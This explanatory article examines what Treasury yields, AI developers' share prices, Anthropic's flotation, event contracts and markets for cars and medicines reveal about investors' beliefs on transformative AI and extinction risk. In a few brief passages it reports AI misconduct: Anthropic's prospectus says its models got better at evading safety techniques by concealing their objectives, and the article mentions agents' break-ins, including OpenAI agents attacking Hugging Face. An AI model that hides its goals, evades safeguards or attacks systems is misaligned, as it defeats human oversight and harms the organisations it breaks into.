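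Actual yields were far below that. The UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the US 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. In the second case, they estimated, traders could easily make $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

Low yields are good evidence against a near-certain early catastrophe but weak evidence against a moderate risk. If all the other terms in the formula added up to zero, a 30-year yield of 1.6% would be consistent with a 38% chance of extinction within 30 years. With more realistic values for impatience and growth, the yield would be consistent only with a smaller chance, but that chance could still be 5% or 10%.

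Investors who foresee extinction can also struggle to profit from it. They can bet that yields will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe can gain only by borrowing now and spending the money. Most people can't borrow much against income they will earn in 20 years, so a well-informed minority might have little effect on bond prices.

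In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues compared real yields with growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. They used inflation-linked bonds where possible, and elsewhere subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary yields. They also tried to remove the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of government default. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real yields rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, with an average of 0.53.

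However, changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in yield changes. The regressions show correlations, and a planned causal test using patents was still unfinished. They also cover ordinary changes in growth, which are far smaller than a rise to 30% a year. None of them measures how yields respond to extinction risk, so the extinction half of the argument rests on theory and the studies of individuals.

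According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper still finds that medium-term real interest rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries, while earlier studies, many of them on shorter-term rates, had found a modest or negative relationship. The new version also gives more attention to uncertainty, and its appendix lists models in which faster growth leaves yields flat or lowers them. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

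### Yields around 30 AI releases

Too many things affect the level of bond yields for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi instead look at how yields changed around dates when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 31 releases of the main models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The releases fell on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

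US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it. Yields also fell on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Under the simple formula, yields would have risen if releases had made investors expect faster growth or extinction.

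Bond yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the falls could be due to chance:

- In the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and counted how often these produced equally extreme changes. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random.
- In the time-shift test, they kept the release dates and moved the yields up to 199 trading days forwards or backwards. This allows one company's release to prompt another's, but it assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also excludes releases after July 7, 2025, because it needs later data for the shifts.

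They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than forecasters had expected, and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values, which measure how likely changes at least this extreme would be if releases had no effect. All the p-values are adjusted because the economists tested many maturities at once.

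| Test and trading days on each side of the release | All 30 dates | 17 "faster" dates | 13 "slower" dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift, 15 days | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift, 30 days | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

There is fairly strong evidence that yields fell around the "faster" dates, but none that they fell around the "slower" ones. The evidence for a fall is much stronger in the 15-day window than in the 30-day window. Yields also fell more around releases that brought the forecast date forward by more. This relationship was clear in the 15-day window but disappeared in the 30-day window.

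Other events could explain part of the result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, and frightened investors tend to buy Treasuries, which lowers yields. Dropping any single date leaves the results similar, but dropping certain groups of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant. The falls in long-maturity yields around "faster" dates remain when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

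Oddly, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, since outside experts sometimes had early access. But in their example, the testing organisation METR received GPT-4.5 seven days early, which covers only part of that period.

One of their checks compares an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if investors came to think extinction more likely, both prices would fall by the same percentage and the ratio between them would stay the same. But the ratio rose around releases, at maturities of nine years or more. A change in the perceived chance of extinction or post-scarcity therefore can't be the only cause of the falling yields, though it could still be one of several.

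The ratio probably rose because investors expected lower long-run inflation. Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) reports that commentators already agreed AI would hold prices down. Lower expected inflation would explain a fall in ordinary yields, but not the fall in yields on inflation-protected bonds.

### Checking the conversion into beliefs

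Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, much like the formula above, to infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields. They use TIPS to calculate interest rates for lending that starts ten years from now, by which time they assume AI will have begun to affect long-run growth. In the model, greater uncertainty about growth would lower these rates more at longer maturities, while lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome would lower them equally at all maturities.

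Rates fell by about the same amount at every maturity, 0.098 percentage points per release compared with ordinary dates. If lower expected growth was the only cause, expected growth fell by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 points a year, with γ at 2. If a smaller chance of an extreme outcome was the only cause, that chance fell by the full 0.098 points a year. These conversions are correct only if the 0.098 is in per cent, but the appendix gives it in "log points", which would mean a fall of almost 10 percentage points.

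The growth figure depends heavily on γ. The average slope in Chow and colleagues' cross-country regressions corresponds to a γ of 0.53, at which expected growth would have to fall by 0.18 points per release.

Andrews and Farboodi also multiply their figures by 30, which gives a total fall of 1.47 points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. These totals are probably too high because the windows overlap heavily and the simple averages used for the conversion don't correct for that. Thirty windows of 61 trading days contain 1,830 days, but the whole period had about 800, so the average day is counted more than twice.

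The second total is hard to believe for another reason. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, unless it rose again between releases. At the end of 2022, US real yields were only 1.6% at both 10 and 30 years. The other terms in the formula would have had to total about −1.3%, even though impatience and expected growth normally make them positive. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

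The two cases also leave out a lesser disaster. With γ at 2, a rise of about 1 in 3,000 in the yearly chance that consumption halves would lower the interest rate by the same 0.098 points at every maturity. Yields could therefore fall because investors became slightly more afraid of an AI disaster they expected to survive.

The September 2025 version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found falling yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both readings are defensible, because the falling yields suggest investors reacted to AI news but don't show what they came to believe.

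### The opposite result for open-weight models

Most of the models in that study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, released between late 2022 and 2025.

Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by roughly 10 around the median open one, within a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release. The effect is close to zero when the two groups are combined. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

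If AI advances moved yields only by changing expected growth or the chance of extinction, both kinds of release should move yields in the same direction, since the technology is similar. Björkegren finds no meaningful difference in yields between better and worse models, or between releases where the Metaculus forecast moved closer and those where it didn't. The forecast result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, though the samples differ. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, yields still fall around the "faster" dates, but the statistical evidence is weaker.

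The pattern could reflect investors' fear that open releases make extinction more likely, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it. It could equally reflect hope that open models, which are cheaper, might spread the gains from AI across the whole economy. Both would raise yields. Investors might also expect companies to borrow more to run open models on their own computers, which would raise interest rates without any change in beliefs about catastrophe.

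### Other reasons for yields to fall

Three explanations allow good news about AI to lower yields even if investors expect faster growth.

In Caleb Maresca's model, the interest rate depends on who buys the bonds. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds may lose income. Suppose workers expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year and shareholders expect theirs to grow by 9%. If the two groups start with equal consumption, total consumption grows by 4% in the first year. If people discount the future by 1% a year (ρ = 1%), each percentage point of expected consumption growth adds one point to the interest rate (γ = 1), and there is no uncertainty, the rate is 5%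 based on total consumption but 0% based on the workers' consumption. If the workers buy the bonds, the rate will be close to zero.

Chow and colleagues answered this kind of argument in their first statement. They expected rich people to dominate the bond market, and people about to become much richer would want to borrow and spend now, which would push rates up. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether future winners can and will borrow against their gains. The result also depends on the model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for the wealth that will give them control of AI labour, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%.

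Ricardo Caballero's explanation is excess saving. In his 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, an AI boom mainly enriches households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Some of their extra savings go into bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers their yields. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect a lower income.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think AI could make US government debt safer. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would demand less extra yield for the risk of holding its bonds. The bond manager PIMCO accepts part of this argument in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. It argues that AI may lower real interest rates over the medium term by improving expectations for government finances and increasing precautionary saving, even if AI raises growth in the long run.

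The explanations have different implications for other prices and incomes. The table compares these implications with what Andrews and Farboodi found around the "faster" dates, except in the second row, where the result covers all 30 dates.

| Explanation | What else should happen | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Investors' own growth forecasts fall | No data on their forecasts |
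| Smaller chance of extinction or post-scarcity | The price ratio of ordinary to inflation-protected bonds stays the same | The ratio rises at long maturities, so this can't be the only cause |
| Bond buyers lose while shareholders gain (Maresca) | Bond buyers expect lower incomes | No data on their expected incomes |
| Excess saving (Caballero) | Wealthy households gain and save more | No household data, and share prices mostly follow their usual path |
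| Safer government debt (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper, and corporate yields fall by less than Treasury yields | The cost of insurance mostly follows its usual path, and corporate yields fall about as much as Treasury yields |

The data count most clearly against the explanation that government debt became safer, but they don't rule it out. The default insurance in the study covers only five years, and AI news could make corporate bonds safer at the same time, which would hide a change in the risk of Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish among the explanations with their data.

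None of the explanations obviously accounts for the lack of a rise around the "slower" dates. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around the "slower" dates and 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. But almost all of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast was nearly always above 95% and had little room to rise.

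To isolate the effect of fear on yields, an economist would need news that made AI look more dangerous but not more useful. The break-ins by AI agents that companies have disclosed since July 2026 come closer to this than model releases do, and they fall outside Andrews and Farboodi's sample. But they also showed how capable the agents were, and OpenAI's later pause in training may have changed how soon investors expected better models. The effect would also be hard to detect. If the news had raised investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years from 5% to 6%, the 20-year yield would have risen by only about 5 basis points.

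## What share prices reveal, and the Anthropic flotation

A share price depends mainly on the profits of one company, whereas a bond yield reflects the prospects of a whole economy, so an AI developer's shares might show what investors think of the danger from its own systems. For most of 2026 this evidence was unavailable for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both were private and had no daily share price. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

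### The part of a catastrophe that shareholders bear

A share is worth the payments investors expect from it, discounted for time and risk. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay damages beyond that. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1.3 trillion, about what Anthropic's were worth after one day of trading, and its systems have a 0.1% chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. (The odds and the damage are invented.) The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the shareholders' part is at most 0.1% of $1.3 trillion, or $1.3 billion. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the rest, which is at least $8.7 billion.

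| Damage | Yearly chance | Expected damage a year | Most that shareholders would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1% | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1.3 billion |

The disaster in the last row is ten times worse than in the row above, but the shareholders lose the same amount. Someone who holds shares in many companies would lose money on the others too, but those losses would affect the prices of the other shares, not the developer's.

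Even the $1.3 billion would be hard to detect in the share price. In the simplest formula, a share is worth its yearly payment divided by the sum of the yearly chance of losing everything and the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of the payments. If that gap is 3 percentage points, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing everything lowers the price by about 3%. Anthropic's shares moved by more than that on four of the five trading days from November 30 to December 4, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor website.

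Investors might deduct more than the expected loss if the disaster also made them poorer. With the risk aversion from the bond examples (γ = 2), a dollar is worth about 1.23 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by a tenth. Investors would then deduct about $1.6 billion for the expected loss of $1.3 billion.

Human extinction would wipe out every share and bond, so an investor who fears it has no reason to prefer another company's shares to an AI developer's. This fear does lower the share prices of companies whose profits lie far in the future, such as AI developers, more than those of companies that will profit soon. But it would lower the share price of a drug company with equally distant profits just as much.

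Share prices should reflect the full cost of smaller disasters if the company has to pay for them, and sometimes more than the damage they do. If an accident costs outsiders $1 billion and a government responds by banning a model worth $100 billion to its developer, shareholders lose up to $101 billion. Investors seem to worry about regulation. WGCU reports that technology shares sank after the US midterm elections in November because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Incidents can also delay a company's fundraising, and OpenAI postponed its own listing after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

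### The offering and the price since

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. CBS News counted risks on 93 of its 335 pages, and Chakravorti puts the risk section at 69,800 words, about 30% of the text. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization". The company also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure.

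Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told The National that orders came to about six times the number of shares available, and The Irish Times reports that around half of the institutions that applied received none.

The first sale, of 980 million shares, raised about $81 billion. The underwriting banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

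The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17. According to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), they first closed below the $83 offer price on November 24 and traded as low as $73.85 the next day. By December 4 they had recovered to $126.00, 52% above the offer price.

The company's total value depends on which shares are counted. Outstanding shares already exist. The fully diluted count adds shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. An asterisk marks a value calculated from the share price and the approximate number of shares.

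| Date | Share price | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion* | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| November 25, close | $82.79 | $1.1 trillion* | $1.5 trillion* |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.4 trillion* | $1.9 trillion* |
| December 4, close | $126.00 | $1.66 trillion | $2.3 trillion* |

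Comparing a valuation based on fully diluted shares with one based on outstanding shares can exaggerate a fall in the share price and make investors look alarmed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, a fall of 35%. The first figure fits the fully diluted count at the opening price, and the second fits the outstanding shares at about $98 each. If the figures were calculated that way, the share price fell by only about 12%.

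### A price with nothing to compare it to

The offering shows that many investors would pay $83 or more for a share in a company that had warned them about human extinction, but not how much more they would have paid without the danger. Measuring that discount would require the share price of an otherwise identical company whose systems could not cause a catastrophe, and no such company exists. Google, Meta and SpaceX, through its AI business, can't serve as the comparison because they build similar systems, and OpenAI has no share price yet.

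Estimates of Anthropic's ordinary value vary too much for an analyst to isolate a discount for catastrophic risk. PitchBook put the shares at $79, while MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an automated investor report, lists price targets from $135 to $300. A discount of 3%, or even 25%, would be undetectable in a range that wide.

The length of the warnings is also a poor measure of the danger, because lawyers list risks to protect the company from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's lawyers listed the company's candour as a risk, because its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation".

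Most of the warnings were familiar. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors who had heard him say so learned little from a similar sentence in the prospectus. The company also published the prospectus more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so there was no market price to move in response.

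A discount could also arise because some investors expect Amodei to put safety ahead of their returns, rather than because they fear a catastrophe. The Irish Times notes that ordinary investors have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe.

Other features of the listing may have pushed the price up. The offering covered less than a tenth of the outstanding shares. When few shares are available and it is hard to bet against them, the most optimistic buyers tend to set the price. Funds that track a share index also have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index, whatever their managers think of AI. The price will be a better measure of investors' opinions as more shares reach the market, beginning with up to 303 million on December 15.

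### Shares around a delay for safety

An event study compares a share with its own past, so it doesn't need a twin company. The researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the market and subtracts that expected movement from the share's actual return around a piece of news. The difference is the abnormal return. For example, a share that normally moves one and a half times as much as the market would be expected to rise by 3% when the market rises by 2%. If it rises by 5%, the abnormal return is 2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these returns over several days.

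The most obvious event to study came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added about $190 billion to the value of the outstanding shares.

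Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. *Anthropic Aktie* says investors took the delay as a sign of strength. Perhaps some did, since a company that avoids a disaster keeps its customers and its freedom to operate. But greater safety can hardly explain the whole rise. Under the simple formula above, with a 3-point gap and an initial 1% yearly chance of ruin, the delay would have had to permanently cut that chance by more than half.

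There was plenty of other news that day. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main world indexes, and an analyst forecast strong revenue growth. Anthropic also published research on AI and the mathematics behind encryption, which helped lift the shares later in the week. MarketBeat describes a wider recovery in AI shares at the time and reports that Anthropic opened at $96.62, so a third of the day's rise came before regular trading started. A researcher with minute-by-minute prices could check how much of the rise followed the announcement.

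The shares also had too short a history for a reliable event study. They had traded on only six days before the announcement, and had risen 11% on the last of them. With movements that large, even a rise or fall of several per cent caused by the delay could have gone undetected.

### Event studies of AI news

A brief search of research preprints found no event study of share prices around AI accidents, safety warnings or training pauses. The 2026 incidents would be difficult to study because OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price when they disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, or when OpenAI paused its training in August and September. In the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, only Meta's disclosure on August 5 and Google's on September 18 involved the systems of companies that were already publicly traded.

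Both companies are large and have other businesses. If AI services make up 5% of a company's value and an incident cuts the value of those services by 10%, the share price should fall by 0.5%. If the price typically varies by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need about 60 similar incidents to distinguish an average fall of 0.5% from chance.

A researcher could look at OpenAI's listed partners instead. On December 4, after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft all fell, while Anthropic rose by 4.1%. The partners' shares evidently respond to news about OpenAI, but Anthropic's rise suggests that bad news for one developer can help its rivals. An accident could likewise help rivals if customers switch, or hurt them if it leads to stricter rules for everyone. These effects could cancel out and leave the rivals' shares unchanged even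 if investors took the accident very seriously.

Existing event studies cover progress in AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares cumulative abnormal returns around model releases for companies whose shares usually move strongly with AI stocks and companies whose shares don't. It separates releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from those by other developers. Its results support using a share's usual movement with AI stocks as a measure of how much AI developments matter to the company. The study covers what AI can do for a company's profits, but not safety.

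*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at three dates in early 2026 when investors learned more about what AI agents could do, from one trading day before the news to one day after. The clearest reaction came around February 24, when share prices fell most among the companies whose revenue was most threatened by AI agents that can modernise old software faster. Trading in technology service companies was about twice its normal level, but so was trading in the comparison group, so the agents may not have been what drew investors' attention. The study describes its results as exploratory.

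These investors were reacting to the damage AI might do to particular companies' profits, which can quickly affect a share price. They would react as sharply to a safety warning only if they believed that the companies they own would pay for the harm.

### News about AI risk and average returns

Researchers can also test whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn higher returns. Investors should receive a risk premium only for a danger that affects much of the market at once, because they can protect themselves against a danger to one company by owning shares in many others.

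Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tests this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mention both AI and risk. A statistical model sorted the words in these articles into 18 topics. Shen kept the 14 that dealt with AI risk, which matched four of the seven kinds of risk in a catalogue maintained at MIT. For each of those four kinds, she measured how much unexpected news there was each day and how each company's shares responded.

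Only news in the "misinformation" category was associated with a return premium. Companies whose shares did best when there was more of this news than expected returned about half a percentage point a month more than those whose shares did worst, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The result held in all 30 versions of one of her main tests.

The label is misleading, though. The category comes from a single topic, and its busiest days coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that investors think such news makes future rules clearer, and that they want a higher return on shares that do badly when the rules are uncertain. The premium also appears in the years before ChatGPT, when few investors could have been worried about today's AI systems.

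Shen's test left out the category closest to catastrophe, the safety and failures of AI systems, because none of the 14 topics matched it closely enough, even though one of the articles is about a leading researcher's fear of human extinction. The test can also detect only a risk premium, so it would miss the effect if investors deducted the expected cost of a disaster from the share price but demanded nothing extra for the uncertainty.

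### Working backwards from valuations

Economists can also ask what investors must believe for today's share prices to make sense. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, do this for the benefits of AI. They begin with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose spending on equipment and buildings rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. If the companies are not wasting this money, they must believe that AI has made their AI operations about 2.7 times as productive, a jump large enough that Wachter and Wachter call it a boom.

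They then use the stock market to estimate how often investors expect another boom after 2030:

- In May 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies paid a dividend of 1.06% of its price.
- Investors want a real return of about 8% a year, which includes 5 points for the risk of owning shares.
- Dividends must therefore grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference.
- A boom adds 1.7 times the previous level of productivity, so a yearly chance of about 4% gives average growth of 7%.

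The last step treats the dividends of the whole market as if they grew as fast as the AI sector, which produced only about 3% of output before the boom. The calculation is also sensitive to the return it assumes investors want. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, or the result of a race in which each company hopes to take its rivals' customers.

The model includes a 3.6% yearly chance of an economic disaster such as a war or depression, but no catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose investors also saw a 1% chance each year of losing everything in an AI catastrophe. They would accept the same share prices only if they expected dividends to grow by 8% a year instead of 7%, which implies a yearly chance of a boom of about 4.7%. The level of the S&P 500 therefore doesn't reveal whether investors expect 7% growth and no catastrophe, or faster growth with some risk of one.

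The risk premium doesn't separate them either. In the version of the model in which AI eventually dominates the economy, the extra return that investors demand for owning shares rises by about 3 percentage points. It rises because shares do best in booms, when people are already rich and need the money least, so investors demand a higher average return. An economist who saw this premium rise might conclude that investors feared a disaster, even though they were actually uncertain about how good things would get.

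### AI shares as a hedge against AI

Fear of AI could raise the price of AI shares, because a worker who expects AI to take away their income might buy shares in the companies that would gain from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) develops this idea. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface and had AI agents write most of the rest. He says the paper still contains minor mathematical errors.

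In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by half. But most of the gain goes to people who own private stakes in AI companies, and the typical household's consumption falls by 25%. Public AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies grow by only 20%. With the model's risk aversion, a dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the singularity as before it. The household will therefore pay more in advance for AI shares, because they pay the most when it most needs the money.

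The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

As the yearly chance of a singularity rises to 1%, AI shares become twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction reduces this difference because AI shares pay nothing if everyone is dead. But a 1% chance of a singularity that might cause extinction still gives AI shares a higher price than a 0.5% chance of a harmless one. Investors can therefore pay a high price for AI shares even if they have considerable fear of extinction.

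The evidence for the hedge is thin. Chen's paper cites the technology-heavy Nasdaq, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but attributes part of the difference to faster profit growth. The model's prices are also far too low. The S&P 500 was trading at 94 times its dividends in May 2026, compared with 26.5 for the most expensive shares in the table.

Few households could afford much protection. To offset a loss of $20,000 a year in a singularity, a family would need AI shares that now pay about $9,100 a year, since their dividends would rise by 2.2 times their old level. At 26.5 times the dividend, these shares would cost about $240,000. The hedge also works only if AI companies prosper while other people suffer. If one of their systems caused an accident that led to ruinous lawsuits or a ban, the shares would fall along with everything else.

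Chen's model and Wachter and Wachter's model give opposite answers on whether AI shares should have a higher or lower return, because they differ on who benefits from AI advances. If the typical investor gets richer when AI advances, AI shares are risky and investors require a higher return to hold them. If the typical investor gets poorer, the shares act as insurance and investors accept a lower return. Share prices alone can't show which kind of investor is setting the price.

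### Betting directly on a catastrophe

An event contract pays a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Its payment doesn't depend on profits or growth, so it seems to avoid many of these difficulties. If a $1 contract on a company's bankruptcy costs 10 cents, traders as a group presumably put the chance of bankruptcy at about 10%.

This reading fails for a contract that pays if humanity goes extinct, because nobody could collect. A contract that pays if humanity survives is no more informative, because it pays in the same circumstances as a safe bond. In the earlier example, investors who saw a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would pay $60.57 for a safe bond that pays $100 at the end. They would pay the same for a contract that pays $100 if humanity is still here in 20 years. A trader who compared the two prices would wrongly conclude that investors saw no risk of extinction.

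For a catastrophe that people survive, the price of a contract that pays out if it happens can overstate its probability. Suppose traders see a 1% chance that an AI disaster will halve everyone's consumption within a year. With γ at 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to them afterwards, so ignoring interest, they would pay nearly 4 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. But if they thought the exchange had only an even chance of still being able to pay, they would offer about 2 cents. An observer couldn't tell from that price how much the odds, the need for money after a disaster and doubts about the exchange had each affected it.

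Very small probabilities are also impractical to trade. A contract that pays $1 if a 1-in-10,000 event happens would be priced at about a hundredth of a cent, much less than the trading fees. The contract also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused the disaster, which could be hard to determine if, for example, terrorists had used a chatbot along with many other sources to make a weapon.

Contracts on smaller events would work better. Traders could bet on whether an AI accident will cause more than $1 billion in insured losses within a year, or whether a government will order a model off the market. The winners would be alive to collect, and neither event would leave everyone desperate for money. Insurers could use the prices, but converting them into a probability of mass death would require a theory of how often small accidents lead to large ones.

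Two people who disagree about extinction can still bet on it if the pessimist gets paid first. Suppose an optimist gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay $150 in ten years if humanity survives. Invested safely at 2% a year, $100 would grow to about $122 in that time, so a selfish pessimist should accept if they put the chance of extinction within ten years above about 19%. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to save enough to repay the loan, even though the pessimist may not expect to be alive in ten years.

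## Where comparisons with other hazardous goods hold and fail

Betting on an AI catastrophe may be impractical, but people have long bought, sold and insured other things that can kill. The markets for cars, prescription medicines, nuclear power and terrorism insurance help show when a price includes a danger and when it doesn't.

### Five conditions

A price is most likely to reflect a hazard when all of these are true:

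- The buyer bears much of the harm, and so has a reason to pay for safety.
- Losses are frequent enough for someone to measure them.
- Losses are largely independent, so one accident doesn't bring thousands of others with it.
- The seller can pay for the harm, which lets courts add its cost to the price.
- Safer substitutes exist, so a worried buyer can choose one.

Three of the conditions (frequency, independence and the ability to pay) overlap with the insurability criteria, and the other two concern customers. When one condition fails, another can sometimes make up for it. For example, if the harm falls on outsiders, a court can make the seller compensate them, and the seller will then charge its customers more.

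### Cars

Car buyers and their families ride in the cars they buy, so they bear much of the harm. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, mostly in separate crashes, which gives researchers plenty of data. Economists compare models and estimate how much more buyers pay for a lower death rate when size, power and other features are equal. Scott Atkinson and Robert Halvorsen did this in 1990 for 112 models from 1978. They had to adjust for who drove each model, because a sports car's death rate partly reflects its drivers. They estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $3.4 million in 1986 dollars, or roughly $10 million today. At that value, a model that lowered its owner's chance of dying by 1 in 5,000 over the life of the car would sell for about $2,000 more than an otherwise identical one.

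Buyers can also find out which cars are safer. Car insurers paid for a safety institute, set up in 1959, that rates models in crash tests. CSIS reports that these ratings have influenced car design for decades.

The $2,000 covers only the people inside the car. A heavier car may protect them but do more damage to whoever it hits, and the buyer has little selfish reason to pay for a stranger's safety. Compulsory liability insurance charges drivers for part of that harm. Massachusetts introduced it in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire later adopted it.

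Even car accidents can share a cause. Takata supplied defective airbags to many carmakers, which had to recall tens of millions of them, and Takata went bankrupt in 2017. Buyers who had carefully compared two brands could have ended up with the same faulty part in either one.

### Prescription medicines

A medicine's price is a poor guide to its danger, even though patients bear the side effects. A doctor usually chooses the medicine, an insurer often pays for most of it, and a patent lets the maker charge more. Society deals with the danger mainly through regulators, who decide whether a company may sell the medicine, and courts, which can make the company pay for harm it failed to warn about.

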